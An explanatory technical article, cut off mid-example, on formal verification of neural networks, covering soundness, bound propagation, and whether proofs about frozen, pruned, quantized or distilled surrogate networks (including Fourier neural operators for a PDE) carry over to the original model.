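# Sound and approximate verification of neural networks: what a certificate on a surrogate model says about the original

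## What does a sound certificate for a neural network say?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves. A proof covers every input in a stated region, usually an infinite set, so it can rule out failures that testing one input at a time cannot. The field developed around safety-critical uses such as aircraft collision avoidance, self-driving vehicles and medical devices, where a small change to an input can produce a large, unwanted change in the output.

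Such proofs take a lot of computation, so researchers sometimes simplify the network first by holding part of it constant, deleting part of it, or training a smaller network to stand in for it. The simpler network is called a surrogate, and the network people want to know about is the original model. Even a correct proof about the surrogate may not hold for the original. What it establishes about the original depends on how the two networks are related, which researchers have to measure or prove separately.

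### Networks, regions and properties

To a verifier, a network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each node takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common one in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU node is active when z is positive, and outputs z unchanged; it is inactive when z is negative, and outputs 0. Layer i therefore computes Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Vᵢ is the layer's values, Wᵢ its weights and Bᵢ its constants.

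A verification query consists of a network f, a region X of admissible inputs, and a property P of the outputs. The question is whether f(x) satisfies P for every x in X. A certificate is a verifier's claim that the answer is yes. Swapping the network, widening the region or altering the property creates a new query, which the old certificate does not answer.

The everyday case is the robustness of an image classifier. The network gives each possible class a score and picks the class with the highest. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, describe the query by the network f, an image x₀, its correct class t, and the set of all inputs within a distance ε of x₀. With the usual measure of distance, this set contains every image in which each pixel value has moved by at most ε. For an image x in the set, subtract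 the score of each wrong class k from the score of the correct class, and keep the smallest difference:

μ(x) = min over k ≠ t of [fₜ(x) − fₖ(x)].

The classifier is robust at x₀ exactly when μ(x) > 0 for every x in the set. If a verifier proves that μ never falls below 0.3, the property holds with a margin of 0.3. The certificate covers one image and the nearby inputs in the set, so it doesn't apply to another test image, or to the same image rotated by ten degrees, unless the set includes those inputs.

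Regions can also be large and have a plain physical meaning. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn away from an intruder. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a bad input between the tested ones.

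In the same experiments, another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice when the intruder is distant and slow. The verifier correctly found that 35 networks violated this property, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A verdict shows only whether a network satisfies the property as written, and this property was stricter than necessary.

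### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

Verifiers usually search for an input in X whose output violates P. They do this with a constraint solver, a program that takes equations and inequalities over some unknowns and either finds values that satisfy all of them or shows that none exist. If the solver returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable), no violating input exists and the property holds. If it returns SAT (satisfiable), the values it found give a counterexample, an admissible input on which the property fails. The result is "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or the method is too coarse to decide. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual competition, which follows this convention. Each specification file describes a counterexample, so UNSAT means that the property holds.

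Of the two definite verdicts, a violation is easier for an outsider to check. Anyone with the network can run it on the counterexample and look at the output, rounding errors aside. There is no comparable test for a "holds" verdict. The competition does not yet require machine-checkable proofs for UNSAT answers, so the reader of a certificate has to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues name such a requirement as a longer-term goal.

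This is where soundness matters. A verifier is sound if each of its "holds" verdicts is true of the model named in the claim. It is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Neither quality is worth much alone. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is perfectly sound, and one that answers "holds" to everything never misses a true property. (Katz and colleagues use "sound" more broadly, for a method whose SAT and UNSAT answers are both correct.)

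A verifier can be carefully designed and still be unsound. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, samples the input region, runs optimisers to search for the most extreme outputs, and answers UNSAT if the range it has found excludes a violation. Its author describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". They are unsound because the search may have missed the worst input.

A soundness theorem covers a verifier's algorithm, but the program that implements it can still contain errors. Troxell and colleagues ran five leading verifiers on queries whose correct answers they had derived by hand, and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug. Most benchmarks could not have exposed such faults, because the correct answers to their queries are unknown. On a 2026 competition benchmark of 200 robustness queries about small image classifiers, the verifier ACT answered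 "holds" on all of them, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, proved 123. ACT may be right every time, but the benchmark's designers had removed the queries for which a standard attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining queries may not reveal an unsound verifier.

### Exact encoding: one case split per ReLU

*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides verifiers into exact methods, which are sound and complete, and over-approximate methods, which are sound but incomplete. An exact method starts from an exact encoding, which translates the network into solver constraints that define the same real-valued function.

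Most of the translation is routine. Every input becomes an unknown, and every ReLU node becomes two, one for its value before the activation function and one for its value after. The weighted sums are linear equations between these unknowns. The region X adds inequalities on the inputs, and the violation of P adds inequalities on the outputs. Solvers handle these equations and inequalities quickly, even with thousands of unknowns.

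The ReLUs make the problem difficult because the equation after = max(0, before) is not linear. However, it splits into two linear cases. The node is either active, with before ≥ 0 and after = before, or inactive, with before ≤ 0 and after = 0. Once a solver has chosen a case for every node, an ordinary linear problem remains. If that problem has a solution, the solution is a genuine counterexample. If no combination of cases has a solution, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

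A network with n ReLU nodes has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive nodes, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network with 300 nodes. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, avoids listing them. It lets a tentative solution violate some ReLU equations, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node into its two cases only after five repairs of that node have failed. It also keeps computing bounds on every unknown. If the bounds show that a node's "before" value cannot be negative, the node is active in every remaining solution and needs no split. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting about 10% of the nodes often determined whether each of the others was active.

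### Bound propagation: a sound answer that may be too loose

Bound propagation gives up the search for individual solutions and tracks ranges. In its simplest form, interval arithmetic, it proceeds as follows:

1. Write down the lowest and highest value of each input.
2. For each weighted sum, compute the lowest possible result by taking the low end of every term with a positive weight and the high end of every term with a negative weight. Do the reverse for the highest result.
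3. Apply the ReLU to both ends.
4. Repeat, layer by layer, until the outputs have ranges, and compare those ranges with P.

No step discards a value that the network can reach, so the final range contains every reachable output and possibly others. Such a range is called an over-approximation.

A network with one input and two hidden nodes is enough to show the effect. Let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + 2h₂,

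and let x range from −1 to 1. For positive x only h₁ is active, so y = x and y reaches at most 1. For negative x only h₂ is active, so y = −2x and y reaches at most 2. The true range of y is therefore [0, 2].

Interval arithmetic gives a wider output range. Both hidden nodes range over [−1, 1] before activation and [0, 1] after it, so the output range is [0 + 2·0, 1 + 2·1] = [0, 3]. The output cannot actually reach 3, because both nodes would have to equal 1, which requires x = 1 for one and x = −1 for the other. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two nodes as independent, although they share an input. If the property is y ≤ 2.5, it is true, but the interval [0, 3] does not prove it, so the verdict has to be "unknown".

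Troxell and colleagues test verifiers for this failure to track shared inputs. The difference ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s) is never negative. If s ranges over [−2, 2], the first term lies in [0, 3] and the second in [0, 2]. A verifier that bounds them separately therefore gets [−2, 3] for the difference, while the true range is [0, 1]. A network can contain many such pairs, and their errors add up.

Better methods keep more than two numbers per node. Huang and colleagues describe backward bound propagation, which bounds each node above and below by linear expressions in the previous layer, then substitutes backwards until the expressions contain only the inputs. In the small example, a straight line through the end points bounds each ReLU from above, giving h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Substituting both gives y ≤ 3/2 − x/2, whose maximum is 2, at x = −1. This proves y ≤ 2.5, because the calculation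 takes into account that both ReLUs depend on the same x. The bound is exact here, but in deep networks linear bounds are usually loose too.

Case splits can remove the slack. If a verifier divides the example at x = 0 and runs plain interval arithmetic on each half, it gets [0, 1] and [0, 2], which is the exact answer. The strongest tools of 2026 propagate linear bounds on a graphics processor, split wherever the result is inconclusive, and compute the bounds again.

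### "Approximate" means two different things

Papers call both over-approximations and surrogates "approximate". The logic of the two is very different.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* what can be concluded from an over-approximation. If every output in the over-approximated set satisfies the property, so does every output of the network, because the set contains them all. If some output in the set violates the property, the network may violate it too, or it may be a false alarm. A loose bound can therefore prevent the verifier from proving a true property, but it never leads to a proof of a false one.

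A surrogate gives no such protection. Deleting the node h₂ from the example network leaves g(x) = ReLU(x). Tests on inputs x ≥ 0 would find no difference between g and the original, because h₂ outputs 0 there. Over the full region, g ranges over [0, 1], so an exact solver will correctly prove that g(x) ≤ 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1, even though the original outputs 2 at x = −1.

| What the verifier analyses | Range for the output | "At most 2.5" (true of the original) | "At most 1.5" (false of the original) |
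|---|---|---|---|
| Original, exact case split | [0, 2] | holds | violated at x = −1 |
| Original, interval arithmetic | [0, 3] | unknown | unknown |
| Original, linear bounds | [0, 2] | holds | unknown |
| Surrogate without h₂, exact case split | [0, 1] | holds | holds |

The bottom right entry is the dangerous one because a reader can mistake the verdict for a statement about the original network. The proof is correct, and the verifier is sound and complete, but only for the network it received. A frozen encoding, which fixes part of the network at the value it takes on one reference input, is a surrogate in this sense, even if the solver is exact.

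### Why anyone simplifies

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. Their argument turns a classic hard problem, 3-SAT, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses over true-or-false variables, and each clause requires that at least one of three variables, or their negations, be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause on the values q₁, q₂ and q₃:

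1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise. A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network adds up the results for n clauses, so it can output n only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that always answered such queries quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do this for NP-complete problems such as 3-SAT. If they are right, exact verification must be slow on some networks.

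Sound verifiers can be slow on some networks and still fast on many, and they have become much faster. In 2017, Reluplex needed about 110 hours in total to prove one ACAS Xu property on 41 networks, and it timed out on four more. In the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu queries, including those for that property, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, though on much stronger hardware. Across the main track, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of 3,373 queries. It also proved all 18 queries about VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, however, because a ReLU that stays in one state throughout the input region needs no case split, and in some of the VGGNet16 queries only a single pixel varies.

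A harder benchmark in the same competition gives a better idea of the present limit. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University took six image classifiers produced by certified training, methods that shape a network's weights so that its robustness can be proven. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness queries for each network, allowing 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, using nearly 35 days of computation without a verdict.

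The designers of these networks trained them with verification in mind, but some queries still time out. For most of the networks, timeouts make up a few per cent of the queries or less, but they reach 14.33% for one wide network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. α,β-CROWN certified that network on 60.28% of the test images. If the property held for every query that timed out, the true figure would be 74.61%, and nobody can currently say where between the two it lies. For the competition, Kaulen drew 60 queries from the whole set, with extra weight on the slow ones, and the best tool decided 38.

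Verification works less well on architectures other than classic ReLU networks. Huang and colleagues write that exact methods do not yet scale to transformers the size of BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by today's standards.

So people simplify the network, including in some of the competition's own benchmarks. For one benchmark, the designers replaced the main body of YOLOv2, a network that finds objects in images, with a much smaller network to make verification easier. Another benchmark concerns learned database indexes, in which several networks form a tree and one network's prediction selects the next. Verifiers handle that selection step badly, so the designers trained a single larger network to replace the tree. Katz and colleagues write that verifiers before Reluplex often considered only a region so small that every ReLU stayed in one state, and treated the network there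 as a single linear function.

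## What happens when part of a network is frozen before it is verified?

Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026), in *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, tried both an exact and a frozen encoding on small Fourier neural operators. These networks predict how a physical field changes over time, such as the concentration of a chemical in water flowing round a ring-shaped channel. The exact encoding gave verdicts that hold for the original network, but it produced proofs only for tiny networks without ReLUs. The frozen encoding worked on larger networks, but its proofs did not apply to the original.

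Here, the original model is the trained network and the surrogate is its frozen version. In this field, "surrogate" usually means the neural network itself, because it stands in for a slower numerical solver.

### From a physical field to a matrix

Scientists describe such a field with a partial differential equation (PDE), which relates its change over time to its variation in space. A conventional solver divides space into a grid and computes the field in many small time steps, which is slow when someone needs thousands of solutions. Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, trained a network on solved examples to map a starting field directly to a later one. On a 256 × 256 grid, one prediction took 0.005 seconds, while the conventional solver took 2.2 seconds. But a network with a low average error can still predict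 a negative concentration or an increase in material that has no source.

The network represents the field on a grid of N points and holds H numbers, called channels, at each point. Every hidden layer sends these numbers down two paths. The bypass path takes weighted sums of the channels at a single point, using the same weights at every point. The other path, the spectral convolution, mixes information across the whole grid:

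1. A Fourier transform rewrites the field as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
2. The layer multiplies the strengths of the low-frequency waves by learned weights and sets the remaining waves to zero.
3. An inverse Fourier transform turns the waves back into values at the grid points.

The layer then adds the results of both paths and a constant, and applies an activation function such as ReLU.

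All three steps of the spectral convolution are linear. Doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two fields is the sum of their separate outputs. Even setting a wave to zero is linear, because it is multiplication by zero. As long as the weights and the grid stay fixed, the whole path is multiplication by a single NH × NH matrix S.

Baheri and Laguna Peralta built S one column at a time. For each column, they fed the path an input that was 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, and recorded the output. To check the result, they compared multiplication by S with the ordinary Fourier code on random inputs. The largest discrepancy was below 10⁻¹⁵.

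For example, suppose the grid has four points and one channel, and the spectral path keeps only the wave that completes one cycle over the grid, with weight 1. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) then gives the output (½, 0, −½, 0), which is the first column of S. For a general field u, the output at point 1 is ½(u₁ − u₃), so it depends on the value at point 3, on the opposite side of the ring.

### The exact encoding and the frozen encoding

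With S in hand, the exact encoding of a layer is short. Write h for the values entering the layer, W for the bypass weights written out for the whole grid, and b for the constants. The layer computes

z = (S + W)h + b, followed by ReLU(z).

This has the same form as a layer of an ordinary ReLU network, so a solver can handle it with linear equations and one case split per ReLU. Baheri and Laguna Peralta passed these constraints to Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver. Its verdicts apply to the original network on that grid, in real-valued arithmetic.

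The difficulty is the size of S. A Fourier transform has a fast algorithm, but the matrix form doesn't use it and connects every value on the grid to every other. S can have N²H² non-zero entries, each of which adds a term to the solver's equations, so a network with L such layers needs on the order of N²H²L terms.

The frozen encoding avoids the matrix. Baheri and Laguna Peralta choose a reference input, evaluate the spectral path on it, and enter the result into the constraints as a constant. At grid point i and channel j, the layer becomes

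zᵢⱼ = Σₘ wⱼₘhᵢₘ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over the H channels at the same grid point, the wⱼₘ are the bypass weights, and cᵢⱼ is the recorded output of the spectral path. The bypass path still responds to the input, but the spectral path no longer does.

The number of terms falls by a factor of N, to the order of NH²L. With 64 grid points and 8 channels, the matrix S has 262,144 entries per layer, while the bypass path needs 4,096 terms.

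It would be easy to take this for a linearisation, which approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus its slope times the distance. Linearising the spectral path would change nothing, because the path is already linear. If h₀ denotes the layer's values at the reference input, then

S h₀ + S(h − h₀) = S h.

The frozen encoding keeps S h₀ and drops S(h − h₀). Baheri and Laguna Peralta call this a zeroth-order substitution because it keeps the value at the reference point and discards the slope. The surrogate agrees with the original at the reference input. At other inputs, the dropped term is the error introduced by freezing the layer, and it grows in proportion to the distance between h and its reference value h₀.

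The dropped term matters physically because the spectral path is the only link between grid points. The bypass path works on one point at a time, as do the network's first and last steps in Li and colleagues' design. In a frozen network of this design, the output at a point depends only on the input at that point. The equation in this study describes material that flows and spreads, so the frozen model leaves out the part of the network that can represent this movement.

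A property proved for the frozen model can fail for the original, as the four-point example shows. If its bypass path has weight 1 and there is no ReLU, the original outputs u₁ + ½(u₁ − u₃) at point 1. The spectral path outputs 0 on a flat reference input, so freezing it there leaves a model that outputs u₁ at point 1. Suppose the property is that no output is negative when every input value is at least 0.1. The frozen model satisfies this for all such inputs, but on the input (0.1, 0.6, 1.1, 0.6) the original outputs 0.1 + ½(0.1 − 1.1) = −0.4 at point 1.

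### The equation, the properties and the admissible inputs

Baheri and Laguna Peralta trained their networks on the one-dimensional advection-diffusion-reaction equation,

∂u/∂t + v ∂u/∂x = D ∂²u/∂x² − λu.

The field u moves at speed v (advection), spreads at a rate set by D (diffusion) and decays at rate λ (reaction). The ends of the domain join up, as in the ring-shaped channel. Each training example combines a random starting field with random values of v, D and λ, but the network does not receive these values as inputs, so it learns an average response over many versions of the equation.

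They checked two properties that follow from the physics:

- **Positivity.** If every input value is at least 0.1, no output value is negative. A counterexample needs a negative output at only one grid point.
- **Mass non-increase.** The mass M(u) is the average of u over the grid. Flow and spreading only move material around, and decay removes it, so the mass should not grow. The property allows a tolerance of 0.05: M(f(u)) ≤ M(u) + 0.05, where f is the network.

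The admissible inputs are fields on a grid of N points. Their values lie between 0 and 5 (between 0.1 and 5 for positivity), and neighbouring values differ by at most 15/N, with the last and first points counted as neighbours. This limit is 1.875 on a grid of 8 points and about 0.23 on a grid of 64. These inequalities define a continuous family of fairly smooth fields.

### Exact results on ten small networks

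The exact encoding was applied to ten networks, each with two channels, 85 to 117 parameters, and a grid of 8, 16 or 32 points. Six have one hidden layer and no ReLUs, so they are linear. The other four have two hidden layers, one of which has ReLUs.

Baheri and Laguna Peralta also searched the original network for violations using two methods that need less computation. The first tested 5,000 random smooth inputs. The second, gradient search, started from a random input and repeatedly made small changes that it estimated would make the violation worse, while staying inside the admissible region. They ran it from ten starting points, with 100 steps from each.

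| Encoding and networks | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 6 linear networks | Positivity | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Exact, 4 ReLU networks | Positivity | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Exact, 6 linear networks | Mass | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Exact, 4 ReLU networks | Mass | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Frozen, 8 other networks | Positivity | 8, for the frozen versions only | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen, 8 other networks | Mass | 0 | 4, of which 3 confirmed on the original | 4 |

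Z3 proved positivity for two networks, taking 0.1 seconds for the one on an 8-point grid and 2.3 seconds for the one on a 16-point grid. To the researchers' knowledge, these are the first sound formal proofs about a neural operator for a PDE. Both networks are linear, which makes the task much easier. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so finding its lowest possible value requires no case splits.

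Z3 also found positivity counterexamples for the other four linear networks and for one ReLU network, whose output fell to −0.063. It timed out on the remaining three ReLU networks. Even on the smallest grid, a ReLU layer with two channels has 16 nodes, and so up to 65,536 combinations of active and inactive nodes.

Gradient search settled these three cases by finding positivity violations on all four ReLU networks, with lowest outputs between −0.088 and −0.577. Z3 therefore could not have proved positivity for any of them. Together, the two methods show that eight of the ten original networks violate positivity somewhere in the admissible region.

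All ten networks also violate the mass property. For each network, Z3 found an input on which the mass grows by between 0.12 and 0.64, well above the tolerance. The researchers ran the original networks on these inputs and saw no difference from the encoded versions, as expected with an exact encoding.

On seven of the ten networks, Z3 found the largest mass violation of any method, 1.1 to 1.6 times as large as the one from gradient search and 1.2 to 2.5 times as large as the worst of the 5,000 random tests. Its advantage was clearest on the linear networks, where it can optimise over the whole region at once. Gradient search was competitive on the ReLU networks, where it found violations of 0.58 to 0.66, compared with 0.12 to 0.64 for Z3. Baheri and Laguna Peralta add that their gradient search was fairly weak and would probably do better with exact gradients and more starting points. A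 solver's distinctive contribution is therefore to prove that no violation exists, and they obtained two such proofs.

### Frozen results on eight larger networks

The frozen encoding was tested on eight other networks with 2, 4 or 8 channels and 117 to 3,249 parameters, on grids of 32 to 64 points. Z3 proved positivity for the frozen version of each network in 0.1 to 2.2 seconds.

The frozen model's structure may explain why these proofs were so quick. If each output depends on the input at only one grid point, the positivity check splits into a separate problem for each point, with one unknown between 0.1 and 5. The solver then doesn't have to check whether a high value at one point could push the output below zero at another. This can happen in the original network, as the four-point example shows.

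The mass property involves the average over the whole grid, so it does not split up in this way. Z3 timed out on four of the eight mass queries and found counterexamples for the other four in 0.03 to 7.5 seconds. Baheri and Laguna Peralta then ran the original network on each counterexample to see whether it fails there too. On three of them, the original's mass grew by 0.25 to 0.63, which confirms the violation. On the fourth, it grew by only 0.02, less than the tolerance of 0.05, so this counterexample was an artefact of the freezing.

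Replay cannot confirm a proof. For positivity, the researchers could report only that none of the eight original networks violated it on the test set. They write that the proofs for the frozen networks agree with this evidence but are not formal guarantees for the originals.

The paper's own exact results give a reason for that caution. Positivity failed on eight of the ten smaller networks when they were searched for violations, but it held on all eight frozen models. The larger networks may in fact violate positivity less often, since they have finer grids and mostly more parameters. But no network was tested with both encodings, and the paper reports only a test-set check of positivity for the larger originals, not a gradient search. The experiment therefore cannot show how often a frozen proof of positivity would be wrong about the original network.

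### What limits the study

Baheri and Laguna Peralta describe their work as a proof of concept. A practical network might have 128 grid points and 32 channels, which gives each layer a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, and they consider this far beyond what Z3 can handle. The largest frozen model has only 3,249 parameters. By comparison, Li and colleagues' networks for two-dimensional fluid flow had 414,517 or about 6.6 million parameters, and their networks for one-dimensional problems had four Fourier layers and 64 channels.

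The activation function is also an obstacle. Li and colleagues used ReLU, but *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025), a review of the field, gives GELU as the typical choice. GELU is a smooth curve that doesn't split into two linear cases as ReLU does, so the exact encoding doesn't cover it as it stands.

The researchers also trained the networks in an unusual way. They drew the hidden weights at random, left them unchanged, and fitted only the output layer, by least squares on 500 examples. The paper calls these hidden layers "frozen", which is unrelated to the frozen encoding. This method is fast because it needs no backpropagation, the usual procedure for adjusting weights layer by layer. *Optimization of randomized neural networks for transfer operator approximation* (2026) gives the general form of such a network with one hidden layer, f(x)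 = Wₒσ(Wx + b), in which W and b stay at their random values and training adjusts only the output weights Wₒ. *Operator Learning Using Random Features* (2024) describes the same idea for neural operators.

A network with untrained hidden weights still recomputes its spectral convolution for every input, so an exact proof about it is a proof about the original. But the frozen encoding fixes the output of that convolution, however the network was trained. Random hidden weights also affect how far the findings generalise. With two channels per grid point and only the output layer fitted, the networks had little capacity to learn the physics, which may be partly why all ten create mass. The encoding would work for fully trained networks of the same form, since it uses only the final weight values.

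For larger networks, Baheri and Laguna Peralta suggest, but did not test, keeping the exact matrix and replacing the solver. Once the spectral path is a matrix, the whole model is an ordinary piecewise-linear network, so specialised verifiers such as α,β-CROWN could take it as input.

Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, criticise a different restriction, that the proof covers the network on only one grid. This applies even to the exact encoding. A neural operator is meant to act on continuous fields, and a field can change between grid points. In their example, a ripple is zero at all 8 grid points but reaches 0.2 between them. A verifier that works on the grid receives identical inputs with and without the ripple, but the ripple shifts the continuous operator's output by 0.1 everywhere, because that operator integrates over the whole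 field.

Hsiang and colleagues' own method propagates bounds for the continuous operator and includes a proven bound on the error of every numerical integral. This is an over-approximation, so its proofs hold for that operator. They applied it to a weather model with 572.5 million parameters and proved that one forecast stays at or below 47.240 °C everywhere in a region covering California. The highest value they found by sampling was 47.194 °C. Freezing is thus not the only way to work with large networks, but this proof is much narrower, because the weather data entering the model stay fixed and only the location varies. They do not certify this model over a set of weather inputs, because their bounds loosen exponentially with the number of layers when the input varies.

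### Other ways to simplify a network

The frozen encoding replaces a computation with one of its values. Other simplifications shrink the network, round its weights or train a new one. They differ in where the simplified network can be expected to match the original.

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) shrinks a network by merging neurons that behave alike. It runs the network on example inputs, records each neuron's outputs, and clusters neurons in the same layer whose outputs are similar. It then keeps one neuron from each cluster and replaces that neuron's outgoing weights with the sum of the cluster's outgoing weights. For instance, if neurons 4 and 5 have outputs z₄ and z₅ and feed the next layer through w₈z₄ + w₉z₅, and z₅ is always close to z₄ on the examples, then (w₈ + w₉)z₄ can replace both terms. If the two neurons agree exactly on the examples, the smaller network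 gives the same outputs as the original on those examples, but the neurons may differ on other inputs.

An experiment by Ashok and colleagues shows that a proof about a merged network may not carry over to the original. They used a classifier of handwritten digits with six hidden layers of 300 neurons. The verifier DeepPoly proved robustness for 197 of 200 images on the original network in 48 minutes. After merging had shrunk the network by 19.4%, it proved robustness for 196 images in 34 minutes. Their method for transferring such proofs to the original adds error terms for the merged neurons. It transferred none of the 196 proofs because the resulting bounds were too loose. With a reduction of 14.7%, it transferred 195.

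Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, prune a network by removing the parts that seem to contribute least. They train the network, rank its neurons or individual weights by size (for neurons, the size of a learned scaling factor), and delete those below a threshold. They then retrain what remains to recover accuracy. Retraining changes the surviving weights, so the pruned network differs from the original in those weights as well as in the deleted parts.

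Before pruning, complete verifiers mostly could not verify networks with 896 neurons and about 50,000 connections within ten minutes of computing time. Removing neurons helped every tool, and some tools, with some settings, could then verify all the networks considered. Removing individual weights helped only on small networks, and only when a large share of the weights, such as 90%, was removed. Guidotti and colleagues intend the pruned network to be the one people use, so the certificate applies directly to that network. It becomes a surrogate certificate only if someone keeps using the unpruned one.

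Developers often quantize a network, storing its weights and running its arithmetic with few bits, so that it runs faster or on cheaper hardware. If they verify the network before rounding it, the high-precision version is the surrogate and the rounded version is the one people rely on. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) points out that verification methods for standard networks ignore rounding errors and are therefore not sound for rounded networks. According to *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022), a network with a robustness proof can become vulnerable to attack after rounding, so the rounded version needs its own certificate. *QEBVerif* (2022) instead bounds the output error that rounding introduces over a region of inputs.

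In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". The student may share no weights with the teacher and can have a different architecture. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses distillation to make networks easier to verify, and states that it does not guarantee that the student and teacher compute the same function.

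One of their examples is DAVE-2, a network with 82,669 neurons that computes a steering angle from a camera image. The verifier Neurify averaged 20,000 seconds per property and still returned "unknown". It took 30 seconds per property on a student with 161 neurons, but the student's mean squared error relative to the teacher was 0.062, above the example's limit of 0.01. On a student with 74,045 neurons, Neurify took 5,000 seconds, and the error was 0.008. Like Guidotti and colleagues, they propose to deploy the smaller network if it passes.

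An average error of this kind can hide disagreement at particular inputs. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) therefore examines whether the teacher and student disagree near examples they classify correctly, and whether the student is as confident there as the teacher. It provides tests and certified checks for both, and concludes from experiments on three standard image datasets that such an analysis is necessary.

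## Which verdicts on a surrogate carry over to the original?

Whether a verdict on a surrogate carries over to the original depends first on the direction of the surrogate's error. Even a surrogate very close to the original can give misleading verdicts. But if the surrogate's output is never higher than the original's, a proof that the surrogate's output never drops below zero also holds for the original, however large the difference between the two.

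### Four ways a surrogate can err

Suppose the property is that the output is at least 0 on a region X, and let f be the original and g the surrogate. A counterexample to g is an input x in X with g(x) < 0. It is spurious if f(x) ≥ 0, because x then violates the property only on the surrogate. The table shows what follows from the relation between f and g alone.

| Relation on every input in X | Proof that g is at least 0 | Counterexample to g |
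|---|---|---|
| g never exceeds f | carries over | may be spurious |
| g never falls below f | may not carry over | carries over |
| g equals f (exact) | carries over | carries over |
| g is too high at some inputs and too low at others | may not carry over | may be spurious |

If the surrogate g never exceeds the original f, then a proof that g(x) ≥ 0 at every input also proves that f(x) ≥ 0 at every input. A counterexample found on g may be spurious, because g(x) = −1 is compatible with f(x) = 2.

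If the surrogate g never falls below the original f, then g(x) < 0 implies f(x) ≤ g(x) < 0, so the original fails at the same input. But g could output 2 where f outputs −1, so a proof that g is never negative does not rule out failures of f.

An exact surrogate computes the same number as the original at every input, so both verdicts carry over. If a surrogate g can err in both directions, neither verdict is guaranteed to carry over, because the original f may be negative where g is too high and satisfactory where g is too low.

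For the property "the output is at most c", the first two rows swap. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) uses this form and builds a surrogate whose output is never below the original's. In its example, the original outputs 3 at some input and the surrogate outputs 5. The surrogate may still be enough to prove that the original's output never exceeds 10, but if the limit is 4, this input is a spurious counterexample. The surrogate has to stay at or above the original only inside the region. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) defines the condition this way, so a surrogate may err in a consistent direction on one region but not on a larger one.

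Properties that involve several outputs also fit the table, because a few extra nodes can turn them into a condition on one number. Suppose output y₂ must never exceed either y₁ or y₃. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz add nodes that compute

z = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃),

which is positive exactly when y₂ exceeds at least one of the other two. The property becomes "z is at most 0". The direction of the error then has to hold for z, and knowing it for each output separately is not enough. If a classifier's scores are 3 for the correct class and 2 for a wrong one, a surrogate that overstates them as 3.5 and 4 reverses the order, while one that overstates them as 5 and 2.1 exaggerates the lead.

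Researchers who verify ordinary programs have a logic for each of the same two directions, and *Gradual Exact Logic* (2024) defines both. A claim in Hoare logic over-approximates the final states that the program can reach from the permitted starting states, while a claim in incorrectness logic gives a set that contains only reachable states, though perhaps not all of them. *Incorrectness Logic for Graph Programs* (2021) explains that the first kind of set can prove the absence of bugs and the second can prove their presence. According to *Mizzle* (2026), O'Hearn observed in 2020 that the second kind is exactly what a bug-finder needs to report only true positives.

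### A frozen term that reverses the verdict

A small example shows how the bottom row of the table works in practice. Ten inputs each lie between −1 and 1, and m is their mean. The original is

f = 0.5 + 0.2m − 0.9m.

The two terms in m stand for two paths through a network, like the bypass and spectral paths of the neural operators. Freezing the last term at the all-zero input replaces it with its value there, which is 0. The surrogate is therefore

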